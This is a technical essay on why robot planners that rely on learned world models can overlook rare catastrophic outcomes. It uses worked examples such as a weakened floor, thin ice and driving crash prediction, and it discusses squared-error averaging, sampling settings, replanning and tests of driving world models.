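# Predicting Rare Catastrophic Outcomes Before a Robot Acts

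## What does a robot predict before it acts, and what counts as a rare catastrophe?

Before moving, many robots simulate the results of several possible actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. This method goes wrong when an action nearly always works but on rare occasions destroys the robot or injures someone. A simulation of the usual result leaves out the rare one, so the dangerous action looks as good as a safe one, and often better, because shortcuts tend to be dangerous. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that engineers of safety-critical systems must reason about what could happen, including rare combinations of events, as well as what is likely.

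Robots face such decisions in many kinds of work. A search robot in a collapsed building puts its weight on floors that nobody has inspected. A demining robot crosses ground that is harmless almost everywhere. Off-road vehicles can tip over on slopes, and a planetary rover can dig itself into sand with nobody there to pull it out. In a home, the danger may be a child walking in near a pan of hot oil. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a left turn across traffic. The most likely future is a clear crossing, but whether the car should accelerate may depend on a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle.

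Take an invented case, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic. A rescue robot can cross a weakened floor in 10 minutes or take a safe detour of 20. The floor gives way once in 100 crossings, and the rescue team counts the loss of the robot as 10,000 minutes. In the most likely future the floor holds, so a robot that looks only at most likely futures compares 10 with 20 and crosses. The expected cost, which multiplies each result by its probability and adds up the products, comes out very differently:

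0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 109.9 minutes for crossing, against 20 for the detour.

The verdict does not hang on the exact figures. If losing the robot costs 10,000 minutes, the detour wins whenever the chance of collapse exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, the detour wins whenever the team values the robot at more than 1,010 minutes. (Expected cost is also not the only way to weigh a disaster; conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only a chosen worst fraction of the outcomes.)

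### The planning loop

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, built a shared version of the loop to compare different predictive models. The robot first takes an observation, typically a camera image. A proposal step produces several candidate plans, and the model simulates each one. A scoring step rates the simulated results against the goal and selects a plan. The robot carries out that plan, or only its first part, then takes a new observation and starts again. For the rescue robot, the candidate plans are crossing the floor and taking the detour, and it travels a few metres before the next round.

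The model in the middle is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change after a given action. Given a picture of a cup near the edge of a table and the command "push ten centimetres to the right", it might return a picture of the cup on the floor. The prediction must depend on the action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this dependence makes it possible to ask, for example, what would have happened after a left turn instead of a right. Many world models compress each image into a short list of numbers and predict the next list instead of a picture, which takes far less computation. An influential early system of this kind compressed frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers.

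To look further ahead, the robot applies the model repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in with the next action. A simulated future produced this way is called a *rollout*. If the rescue robot plans to take ten steps forward, the model predicts its position after the first step, uses that position to predict where it will be after the second, and so on to the tenth. Errors in each prediction carry into the next, so long rollouts drift away from what would actually happen.

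The *planner* is the program that compares candidate actions by their predicted results and picks one. In the rescue case, it compares 10 with 20 and picks the smaller. The world model predicts results but does not choose between actions, and *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) stresses that it cannot propose them either. Used alone, it needs a search procedure that samples hundreds or thousands of action sequences, scores them all, and concentrates the next round of sampling around the best. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the world model from a *policy*, which goes straight from a situation to an action. Separating the model from the planner helps after an accident, because an investigator can ask whether the model failed to predict the hole or predicted it and the planner gave it too little weight.

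For each decision, the planner in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tries 4,500 action sequences, 300 in each of 15 rounds. Each sequence usually covers 25 elementary actions. The simulated robot carries out the first ten and then plans again.

When a robot replans, each new rollout starts from a real observation, so the model's errors build up only over one short horizon (*MA-WAM*, 2026). *Physical AI* (2026) adds two conditions: the model must rank the relevant actions correctly, and replanning must be fast enough that the observation is still current. But replanning can't correct a mistake that the robot doesn't survive, such as a fall through the floor.

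Within those limits, the loop helps. Zhang and colleagues added a world model to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) for a task where a simulated robot had to identify a partly hidden object. Accuracy rose from 50.27% to 64.79%, and the average number of steps fell from 6.24 to 4.06. But better task success is not evidence about rare accidents, because a world model that leaves out every accident could still produce it.

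### Acting without knowing the true state

So far we have assumed that the robot knows where it stands and what the floor is like. According to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), a real robot never knows its exact state, because its sensors make errors and its information is limited. It can instead keep a *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible true states of its surroundings. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe a robot lost in an office building. It is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. They rejected keeping only the most probable state as insufficient in general, because a lost robot should behave differently from one that is not lost, perhaps by stopping to read a sign.

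The standard mathematics for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, together with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each observation given the new state, and a reward for each action in each state. After every action and observation the robot revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

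new belief in a state ∝ (probability of the observation in that state) × (probability of having arrived in that state)

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) illustrates the model with a classic puzzle. A treasure lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds and listens once, it becomes 85% sure where the treasure is. A planner that trusted the most likely state would then open that door, but the expected reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the agent's belief rises to about 97% and the expected reward for opening the door rises to about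 +6.7.

For the rescue robot, the equivalent of listening is tapping the floor or leaning on it with one leg. Kaelbling and colleagues note that almost every action both changes the world and yields information. For example, a robot may learn from a crash that it has entered a dead end. Some planners simplify this, as *Seeing is Believing* (2025) does by treating each action as either changing the world or yielding information, but not both. That assumption suits a tap on the floor better than a step onto it, because a step may both reveal that the boards are weak and break them.

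Solving a POMDP exactly is computationally intractable, and for years roboticists considered the framework impractical. Approximate sampling methods have since made it usable for many realistic problems.

### Four answers to the same question

Ask a world model what follows from crossing the floor, and the answer can take four forms.

The first prediction is the single most likely future, in which the robot reaches the far side in 10 minutes. It accurately describes what will probably happen, but a robot that acts on it will go straight onto the floor.

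A model can instead return the average future, but this isn't safer. Suppose the robot falls three metres in one of 100 crossings. Its average final height is then three centimetres below floor level. The predicted scene shows the robot almost at the far side and slightly too low, a state that never occurs, and a planner would score it at roughly 10 minutes. If the planner scores each future separately and then averages the scores, it gets 109.9 minutes. The planner's choice of route depends on the order of these two steps. Because of how engineers train them, many world models return the average scene before the planner has scored anything.

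A third kind of model samples a few complete possible futures, and in each one the floor either holds or breaks. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on a task close to the rescue case, in which a simulated agent moves between two rooms and can fall through a cracked floor at one of the two doors. Their planner reached the goal in 57.5% of episodes with one predicted future, and in 79.5% with eight sampled futures and the same scoring rule. However, a typical hazard crossing in their tests failed half the time, so eight samples would nearly always include a fall. If the floor broke only once in 100 crossings, all eight samples would usually show it holding.

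The most complete prediction is a full distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible future. For the rescue floor, it has two entries: 99% for a 10-minute crossing and 1% for a collapse. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) treats a world model as implicitly representing such a distribution, and the most probable path as only one of the things that can be computed from it. A street full of people has more possible futures than any computer could list, so in practice planners use samples.

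An agent with a world model that can generate several futures may still generate only one, or none. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents built on language models often did not use a world model available to them as a tool. When they did, a common misuse was to generate only one deterministic future.

### Chance and ignorance

The 1 in 100 figure can rest on very different evidence. Engineers may have loaded thousands of floors just like this one and found that one in a hundred broke, for reasons no measurement could detect beforehand. Or the model's training data may have included no such floor, in which case the figure is little better than a guess.

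*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains even with a perfect model. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more evidence could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

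If the robot must choose now, the difference between the two versions of the floor doesn't affect its choice. Both have an expected loss of 109.9 minutes, so it takes the detour either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced decisions but point out that many decisions are not forced. The kind of uncertainty matters when a robot can wait or collect more information, because a closer look helps only if there is something to find out. For irreversible actions, Ma and colleagues turn this into a rule that the robot should sense further, wait if it can, or switch to a backup plan while a critical uncertainty remains unresolved.

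Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink with more data of the kind the model already has. Young's example uses coin flips, but the same point applies to a robot that has trained only on concrete floors and now faces old timber. If runs on concrete give no information about timber, a million more of them would leave the uncertainty unchanged, while a few tests on timber could remove much of it. Rare catastrophes often present this problem, because the ordinary runs that fill a training set may give no information about the conditions in which things break.

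### Costly and irreversible outcomes

A robot that wedges a wheel in a doorway and needs an hour to work it free has had a bad outcome, but it can still finish the job. Chowdhury and colleagues define an *irreversible outcome* as a set of states that the robot cannot leave and that does not contain its goal. Wang and colleagues use the opposite concept, *recoverability*, which is the existence of a feasible and timely path from a degraded state back to an acceptable one. The path must be timely because a rescue robot that needs two days to climb out of a basement would be too late to help the person it went in to find.

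The formal definition does not mention harm, so it includes a robot that locks itself in an empty cupboard but excludes a car that hits a pedestrian and could still drive to its destination. A branch is any one of the futures that could follow from the same situation and action. A *catastrophic branch* is an unlikely one that ends in severe harm or in a state from which the robot cannot recover, which covers both cases. Some catastrophic branches don't affect the robot's choice of action. If the ceiling is equally likely to collapse on either of two routes, simulating the collapse won't help the robot choose between them. Ma and colleagues call credible branches "consequential" only if they change whether an action is feasible, acceptable or recoverable.

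The designer has to choose the penalty for an irreversible outcome, and when the outcome is rare, that choice can determine which plan the robot picks. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, a direct path over ice takes 10 units of time, a detour takes 20, and an agent that falls through loses the whole episode of 50. The ice breaks half the time, so crossing averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 units and the detour is better. If the ice instead breaks once in 100 crossings, the average drops to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 = 10.4, and a planner that knows the exact odds crosses the ice. Counting a fall as one failed episode is reasonable in a simulator, where the next episode starts with a fresh agent, but a rescue team with only one robot also has to count the loss of the robot.

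## Why does predicting the most likely future hide disasters?

If a planner has the probability that the ice will break, it can weigh the risk of a fall against the detour. Most planners lack this probability and rely on futures predicted by a world model. Several ordinary choices in training, sampling and scoring can remove the fall from those futures before the planner compares routes.

### Squared error and the average outcome

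Chowdhury and colleagues used LeWorldModel, a published world model that compresses each camera frame into 192 numbers. Training reduces the squared distance between the model's prediction and the frame that followed. When the same action can have two outcomes, this pushes the prediction towards a point between them.

Suppose one of the numbers the model predicts is 1 when the agent is safe on the ice and 0 when it has fallen through, and the ice breaks half the time. Always predicting 1 gives a squared error of 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, so the average error is 0.5. Always predicting 0 gives the same average. Predicting 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25 every time, so training settles there, even though 0.5 matches neither outcome. If the ice breaks once in 100 crossings, the best prediction is 0.99, which is almost the same as predicting that the agent is safe. *Reading,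 Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the same tendency in video prediction, where squared-error training can favour an average of incompatible outcomes.

In the thin-ice example, crossing takes 30 units of time on average and the detour takes 20. The averaged prediction shows no fall, so the planner estimates that crossing will take 10 units and chooses it. LeWorldModel's planner has a second problem: it scores a plan by how close the predicted end state is to the goal. An agent stuck in the ice five steps from the goal can therefore score better than one five steps into a safe detour. With this score, even futures that show the fall help only a little. Sampling futures raised success by an average of 6.5 percentage points over four tasks, compared with at least 20 points on every task when Chowdhury and colleagues scored each future by the time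 it would need to reach the goal.

### The mean trap

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that in some worlds no planner, however clever, can work out the risk from the average. They call this the *mean trap*.

The theorem concerns planners that know only one thing about how the world responds: the average next state after each action. Such a planner may use any scoring rule, search for as long as it likes and replan as often as it likes. Let *L* be the length of an episode, *T* the time a successful crossing takes, and *p* the chance that the crossing ends in an irreversible outcome, which costs the whole episode. *T* must be longer than the planner's horizon and shorter than *L*. The theorem then states that there are two worlds with identical average predictions, only one of which contains the fall, such that the planner's expected losses in the two worlds add up to at least

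⌊p(L − T)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A loss here is the extra time the planner takes compared with the best possible policy for that world. For the thin ice, *p* is 0.5, *L* is 50 and *T* is 10, so the bound is 0.5 × 40 / 2 = 10 units.

Both worlds in the proof start with a choice between crossing and a detour, and the two routes do not meet again before the goal. With the numbers from the ice example, the detour takes 20 units in both worlds. In the harmless world, crossing always leads to a state whose numbers lie exactly halfway between "safe on the ice" and "fallen". The agent then walks on to the goal, taking 10 units in all. In the dangerous world, crossing leads to the safe state half the time and the fallen state the other half, and the agent cannot leave the fallen state.

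The average next state after crossing is the same in both worlds, and so is everything else the planner can know, so it must cross with the same probability, *q*, in both. In the harmless world each detour wastes 10 units, so the expected loss is 10(1 − q). In the dangerous world crossing averages 30 units and the detour takes 20, so the expected loss is 10q. The two losses add up to 10 for any value of *q*. A planner that always crosses loses an expected 10 units in the dangerous world, one that always takes the detour loses 10 in the harmless world, and one that tosses a coin loses an expected 5 in each.

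For rarer failures, the bound is informative only if the loss is very large. If the ice breaks once in 100 crossings, the bound is 0.01 × 40 / 2 = 0.2, which rounds down to zero. But if we replace the 50 units with 10,000 minutes, the value the rescue team places on its robot, the bound becomes 49 minutes.

The theorem also doesn't show that every frozen pond belongs to such a pair of worlds. In the harmless world, the halfway state has to be one that can actually occur, but a real camera might never produce a frame that matches the average. A robot could in principle treat a prediction of such an impossible frame as a warning. But if the chance of falling is 1 in 100, the average is only a hundredth of the way from safe to fallen, and ordinary prediction error would probably hide the difference.

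Extra search did little in the experiments either. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans to a planner with one predicted future, its average success over four tasks rose from 59.6% to 61.8%. The net gain came entirely from one task.

### Checking the predictions for a fall

The same researchers also checked whether the predictions included the fall. They took short segments of the recordings in which the agent, or the object it was moving, was near a hazard but had not yet fallen. They used a simple classifier to label each predicted next state as fallen or not fallen.

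They compared a single prediction from LeWorldModel, 32 predictions made with dropout, and 64 from a sampler they had trained to reproduce the spread of real outcomes. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each pass. Its predictions differ because of the network's uncertainty, which may have little to do with randomness in the world. The table shows the share of stretches for which a set of predictions included both a fall and a safe outcome.

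| Hazard | Stretches that really ended in a fall | Single prediction | Dropout | Trained sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 1.2% | 0% | 11.9% | 31.0% |
| Cracked floor at a door | 5.5% | 0% | 8.7% | 31.0% |
| Patch that breaks a robot arm | 2.3% | 0% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Pit that a pusher can fall into | 1.5% | 0% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

The zeros are unavoidable, since one prediction can't show two outcomes. The stretches where a fall did follow are more informative. In those, the classifier labelled the single prediction as not fallen, though it clearly detected the fall in the real next frame.

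Many of these stretches probably carried no immediate danger, so the sampler's 31% is better than it may look. On the ice itself, the real fall rate was about 29%, far above the 1.2% for all stretches in that task. The sampler also ranked the stretches well. On the ice task, it had a 0.88 chance of giving a stretch that ended in a fall a higher share of falls than one that did not, compared with 0.64 for the single prediction and 0.5 for guessing.

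To get this result, Chowdhury and colleagues drew half of the sampler's training sequences from moments when a random outcome could come next. They identified these moments from the simulator's record of positions, which a robot in a real building does not have.

### A rare event's share of the training loss

A model trained on likelihood can in principle represent both outcomes. It assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and its loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Averaged over many examples, this loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct, so the method has no built-in bias toward safe futures.

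Misjudging the probability of a rare event adds little to a model's average loss. Suppose the rescue floor gives way once in 100 crossings. A model that gives the collapse its correct 1% has an average loss of 0.056, and a model that gives it only 0.1% has an average loss of 0.070. Correcting this tenfold error lowers the average loss by 0.014. Reducing the loss by 0.015 on each ordinary crossing, perhaps by better predicting how dust moves in the robot's lamplight, would lower the average slightly more. A network with limited capacity may well learn to predict the dust first. The loss also does not include the 10,000 minutes, so it would be the same if the floor were a centimetre above the ground.

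Engineers could add the harm from an accident to the loss, but this only helps if the accident occurs in training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) points out that ordinary training may never sample a very rare, very harmful event, in which case the event has no effect on the resulting model. If a floor collapses on average once in 1,000 crossings, a training set of 1,000 crossings has about a 37% chance of containing no collapse. The paper suggests estimating the chance of the event from the structure of the network instead of waiting for it to occur. This is a proposal for future work, and the paper's main results concern networks with random weights.

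### Settings that favour typical outputs

Even a model that has learned the right odds may not produce futures at those odds. Many generative models have a setting called *temperature*, which raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the rescue floor's 99% chance of holding and 1% chance of collapsing become 0.9801 and 0.0001 before rescaling, so the model generates a collapse about 1 time in 9,800 instead of 1 in 100.

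*Nucleus sampling* keeps only the most likely outcomes needed to reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 95%, the safe crossing reaches it alone, so the collapse can never appear. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) notes that this method and top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely options, inevitably limit the variety of what a model generates.

Image generators commonly use *classifier-free guidance*, which pushes each output to match the prompt more closely. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) reports that this produces sharper images but systematically suppresses less common kinds of result. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance first pulls samples towards the average of all possible results, then towards the dominant kinds, and finally reduces the variation within each kind. These findings come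 from image generation, but a world model built on the same kind of generator would have the same bias if its engineers kept this guidance.

People choose these settings because typical outputs tend to look better. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) notes that most work on generative models lowers the temperature to improve quality. It also notes that some methods help a model represent rare events from its training data without making it more likely to generate them.

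Raising the temperature makes rare outcomes appear more often, but it then overstates their odds. At a temperature of 2, the collapse would appear in about 9% of the robot's predicted futures, and a planner that treated this as the true probability would avoid floors that are worth crossing.

### Scoring the best of several guesses

Researchers often score a model that predicts several futures only on its best prediction. If it predicts six paths for a pedestrian, the score is the distance between the real path and the nearest of the six. This allows for the fact that nobody can know in advance which path the pedestrian will take, but it ignores the probability the model gives each path. A model that gives "steps into the road" a 1% chance scores the same as one that gives it 40%, as long as both include that path. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*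 criticizes this method, called best-of-many scoring, for hiding probability assigned to the wrong outcomes.

The score can also favour a model that omits the disaster. Suppose one model uses all six guesses on slightly different safe crossings of the rescue floor. It is off by 0.1 metres when the floor holds and by 3 metres when it breaks, so its average error is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.129 metres. A second model uses one guess for the collapse, which leaves fewer for safe crossings, and it is off by 0.15 metres in every case. The first model has the lower average error, although only the second could have warned the robot about the collapse.

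The survey recommends fixing the starting situation and the actions, generating many futures, and checking whether they cover the distinct outcomes that can occur, leave out impossible ones, and match the real frequencies. Rewarding variety alone would not solve the problem, because a model can produce futures that differ in meaningless ways. Researchers have begun to run such tests on end results in limited scenarios, but testing long sequences of actions this way is still an open problem.

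### Planning on the most likely outcome

Planning researchers met a simpler form of this error long before current world models existed. In their problems, the planner receives a list of each action's possible results and their probabilities. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that keeps only the most likely result of each action. This removes chance from the problem, so a fast conventional planner can solve it. The program follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from its current state.

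FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004, against programs that reasoned about the probabilities. Its results on two versions of a driving problem show where the method fails. In both, a car may get a flat tyre. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials of the version where the driver can phone for a spare at a penalty, but in only 7 of 30 trials of the version where a flat tyre with no spare at hand ends the trip. In that second version, one of the two routes had spares along the way, and a rival program succeeded every time. Yoon and colleagues write that the planner is "completely unaware" of dead ends that it dropped at the start.

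Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when this kind of planner does worse than one that keeps the probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. There must be more than one way to the goal, the planner's choice must affect which way it goes, and one choice must make a dead end more likely than another choice does. Both choices must also have some chance of success, since otherwise avoiding the dead end would be trivial.

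*Climber*, a very small problem from Thiébaux and Little (2008), meets all these conditions. Someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one action and is fatal 40% of the time. Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two actions and always works. The most likely result of the unaided climb is a safe landing, so a planner that considers only that result chooses the shorter plan despite the 40% risk of death.

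A planner can consider every outcome and still overlook a disaster. A later version of FF-Replan turned each possible result into a separate action that the planner could pick. It reached the goal more often than the original on six of the 20 problems in the 2004 competition and equally often on the other 14. But it plans as if it could choose which result happens, so on the roof it would select "climb down and land safely". In the driving problem without a phone, it too succeeded in only 7 of 30 trials.

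The "most likely outcome" is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the model divides up the possibilities. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) found that actions often had two or three results with similar probabilities, and that a model sometimes split the expected result into several unlikely variants. If a model listed 200 slightly different safe crossings of the rescue floor, each with a probability of about 0.5%, the collapse, at 1%, would become the most likely single outcome.

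Over a long mission, by contrast, the most likely future can show the robot coming home even when it will probably be lost. Suppose the robot has to cross 100 such floors. The most likely future is the one with no collapse, which has a probability of about 37%. The chance of a collapse is about 63%, but it can come at any of the 100 crossings, and none of those futures has a probability above 1%.

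Some planners for robots that cannot observe their true state take a related shortcut. They assume that the robot will always receive the most likely observation, which can work when the likely observations cluster around one value (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017, *POMCPOW*). A rescue robot that planned this way might expect every tap on the floor to sound solid and have no plan for a hollow sound.

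### When replanning comes too late

Replanning works only if the robot can continue from wherever a surprise leaves it. *POrTAL* (2025), a robot planner that borrows from FF-Replan, gives a harmless example in which a robot searches for a cup. The robot goes to the desk, where the cup is most likely to be. If the cup isn't there, the robot walks back to check the kitchen table it passed on the way, so the wrong guess only adds some walking.

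On a weak floor, replanning more often would help only if the robot noticed a warning, such as a creak, before it fell. Chowdhury and colleagues compared two tasks much like the two driving problems. In one, random shoves knocked the agent off course but nothing was irreversible, and a planner that predicted a single future reached the goal in every episode. When thin ice replaced the shoves, the same planner succeeded in 77.5% of episodes.

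Simplified planning can still be useful. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) reports that a planner can find successful policies very quickly, even in problems with dead ends (states with no way out), if its designers choose carefully which outcomes to keep. However, the approach offers few guarantees about the quality of those plans. Dead ends also cause trouble for newer methods. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses intermediate goals to guide its search, and finds that in problems with dead ends, a badly placed goal can quickly lead a greedy planner to fail.

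### Likelihood and risk

Ma and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between likelihood and risk, where the futures that matter most for a decision are often not the most frequent ones. They add that the fraction of dangerous events in the data shrinks rapidly as situations become more complicated and involve more road users.

Choosing actions by expected cost, as the rescue robot did when it took its detour, would work with a perfect model and unlimited computing time. But Ma and colleagues argue that a model may never have represented the dangerous future at all. If it discards the difference between a clear street and one with a parked van that could hide a pedestrian, no later calculation of risk can reliably restore it. They conclude that the designer has to consider danger when deciding what the model should represent and which futures it should simulate.

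They also object to reducing each future to its probability times its severity. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 minutes and a 50% chance of losing 200 minutes both give an expected loss of 100 minutes, but a team might test the floor in the first case and allow more time in the second.

They would test whether a future is consequential by removing it and seeing whether the decision changes. The test also requires specifying where the removed probability goes. If the collapse's 1% probability goes to the safe crossing, the rescue robot's expected crossing time drops from 109.9 minutes to 10, and it switches from taking the detour to crossing the floor.

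Ma and colleagues suggest adding terms for risk, value and the chance of recovery to the usual training objective so that models keep such futures. They warn that engineers who show a model rare events more often than these occur must correct the model's probabilities afterwards. They give the objective as an illustration and have not trained a model with it.

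## Do current world models foresee accidents that are about to happen?

Current world models usually fail to foresee imminent accidents, at least in driving, where researchers have tested the question most directly. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison team started two published world models half a second before real crashes. The predicted video showed no crash about nine times in ten. The team then trained a model on accident footage, and that model predicted most of the crashes.

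### What driving data leave out

Driving datasets such as nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM consist almost entirely of trips without a collision. Crashes are rare, nobody can safely stage many of them on public roads, and the drivers who collect the footage usually brake or swerve in time. When a pedestrian steps into the road in these recordings, the next frames nearly always show everyone unharmed. A model trained on them therefore has *survivorship bias*, because it learns what follows a dangerous situation almost entirely from situations that ended safely.

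A model could reproduce the odds in its data perfectly and still predict a safe ending, because its data contain only safe endings. This fault is separate from the averaging of outcomes under squared-error training. If a rescue robot's operators always stop it when a board creaks, its recordings will contain many creaks but no falls. They also won't show what happens when the robot keeps walking, and a planner needs that information before it can rule that action out.

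### Half a second before impact

The Madison researchers took 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. In every scene, the car carrying the camera was involved in the crash. They started each prediction about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact. The model received one camera image and the path the car actually drove, but nothing about how other road users would move, and generated a 25-frame video. People then labelled each video as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had produced it.

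Given a single image from 0.5 seconds before a collision, Vista, a model from 2024, predicted the collision in 9% of scenes, and GEM, from 2025, in 12%. Both did worse when they started earlier. The researchers' own model reached 86%. A single image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving, so the test is harder in that respect than real driving, but all three models had this limitation.

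The researchers also sorted the crash-free videos by what kept the crash from happening. Most often, the camera car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common pattern, the gap stopped closing because the other vehicle kept pace or the whole scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the rest, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded out of the picture. In one scene where a van crossed the camera car's path and the two collided, the van vanished in Vista's video and the camera car stopped in GEM's.

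The first pattern is especially bad for planning. When a planner uses the world model to predict what will happen if the car keeps going, the model generates a video of the car braking. The planner then gives "keep going" a good score because the car braked in the video.

Each model generated only one video per scene, so Vista's 9% could mean that every scene has a small chance of producing a crash video, or that Vista can generate crashes for a few scenes and not for the rest. If every scene had a 9% chance, a planner that generated eight videos would see at least one crash 53% of the time. If Vista could generate crashes for only nine scenes, extra videos would add nothing. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary sampling does miss some bad outcomes that a video model can generate. Its method steers the video's initial random noise towards a described event, such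 as a spill or a collision, and raised the share of such outcomes detected from 54% to 94%. But the method searches for futures the model already treats as plausible, so it can't be relied on to produce a crash of a kind missing from the training data.

### Training on accidents

The Madison researchers built their *neutral world model* by further training Stable Video Diffusion, a published video generator, on both nuScenes and MM-AU. Of the 15,639 training clips, 6,194 showed crashes. The researchers repeated clips of turns five times to offset the large amount of straight driving. Crashes then made up 41% of the training samples.

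The training loss also changed. It keeps the ordinary weight across the whole image and adds extra weight in the regions occupied by other road users, because those regions may be only a small part of the image.

To test this change, the researchers prescribed new paths for vehicles and pedestrians in 158 nuScenes scenes, including paths that led into the camera car. With the extra weight, the generated road users followed their paths more closely, and the improvement was largest for pedestrians. But the 100-crash test compares only the finished model with Vista and GEM, so it does not separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of the accident videos.

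But the neutral model also gave more false alarms. It predicted a collision in 8% of 50 safe clips from MM-AU, against 2% for Vista and GEM. That 8% is only four clips, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 19%. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%.

When crashes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real warnings. Suppose one driving situation in 1,000 is half a second from a crash, a far higher rate than on any real road. In 100,000 situations, the neutral model would predict 86 of the 100 crashes, plus about 8,000 that never happen. A false-alarm rate of 1% would still produce about 1,000 false alarms.

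The safe MM-AU clips were also fairly easy because they came from the earliest part of each video, before anything unusual happened. We therefore don't know how often the model predicts a crash when two cars nearly touch but drive on. A model that had only learned that close vehicles collide could do well on both tests.

### Did better predictions lead to better choices?

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* also tests a planner that uses the predictions. The researchers picked 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which one driving program's path scored above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another's scored below 0.2. A world model generated one video for each path. A fixed formula then rated the videos and paths for safety, progress and comfort, and the planner chose the path with the higher rating.

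The planner's chosen paths scored 0.637 on average with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always taking the better path would score 0.959, and choosing at random would score between 0.48 and 0.58. From these averages, I estimate that the planner took the better path in about 58% to 66% of scenes with Vista and 77% to 82% with the neutral model, so even with the neutral model it chose badly in roughly one scene in five.

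In a road test, the researchers used an electric van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. They ran six trials on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, two of them with snow on the ground. In three trials, the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers took five images from before the dummy began to cross and five from after. For each image, the planner chose whether to keep driving or brake, and the researchers counted the human driver's action as correct.

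Before the dummy started crossing, the planner was right every time with Vista and 90% of the time with the neutral model. Once the dummy was crossing, it was right 30% of the time with Vista and 100% with the neutral model. With the neutral model, the planner made three mistakes, all of them braking early, in the last image before the dummy moved. With Vista it made 21 mistakes, and each would have kept the van driving towards the dummy.

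These figures come from only six trials. Each trial supplied ten similar images, so the 60 images amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. The planner also could not choose to swerve. A person drove the van, and the models processed the recorded images afterwards, so the van never acted on a prediction. The neutral model needs about 23 seconds to generate one video on a single graphics processor, during which a van moving at 3 metres per second travels about 70 metres.

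### Newer driving models

In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 200 recordings of ordinary driving. The models included Orbis 2 and Cosmos3, both from 2026 and newer than Vista and GEM. Each model received up to two seconds of video and generated 16 possible continuations. The researchers measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead in both the generated videos and the real one.

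Each recorded situation happened only once, so its true odds are unknown. But if a model's odds are right, the real distance is a seventeenth draw from the same distribution as the model's 16 predictions, and it has a 2 in 17 chance, or 11.8%, of being the smallest or largest of the 17. In the test, the real distance fell outside the range of the 16 predictions in 28% of cases for Orbis 2, the best model, 51% for Vista and 61% for DriveLaW-Video, the worst. In one recording, which Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem, the car ahead braked, but it did not brake in any of Orbis 2's 16 predictions.

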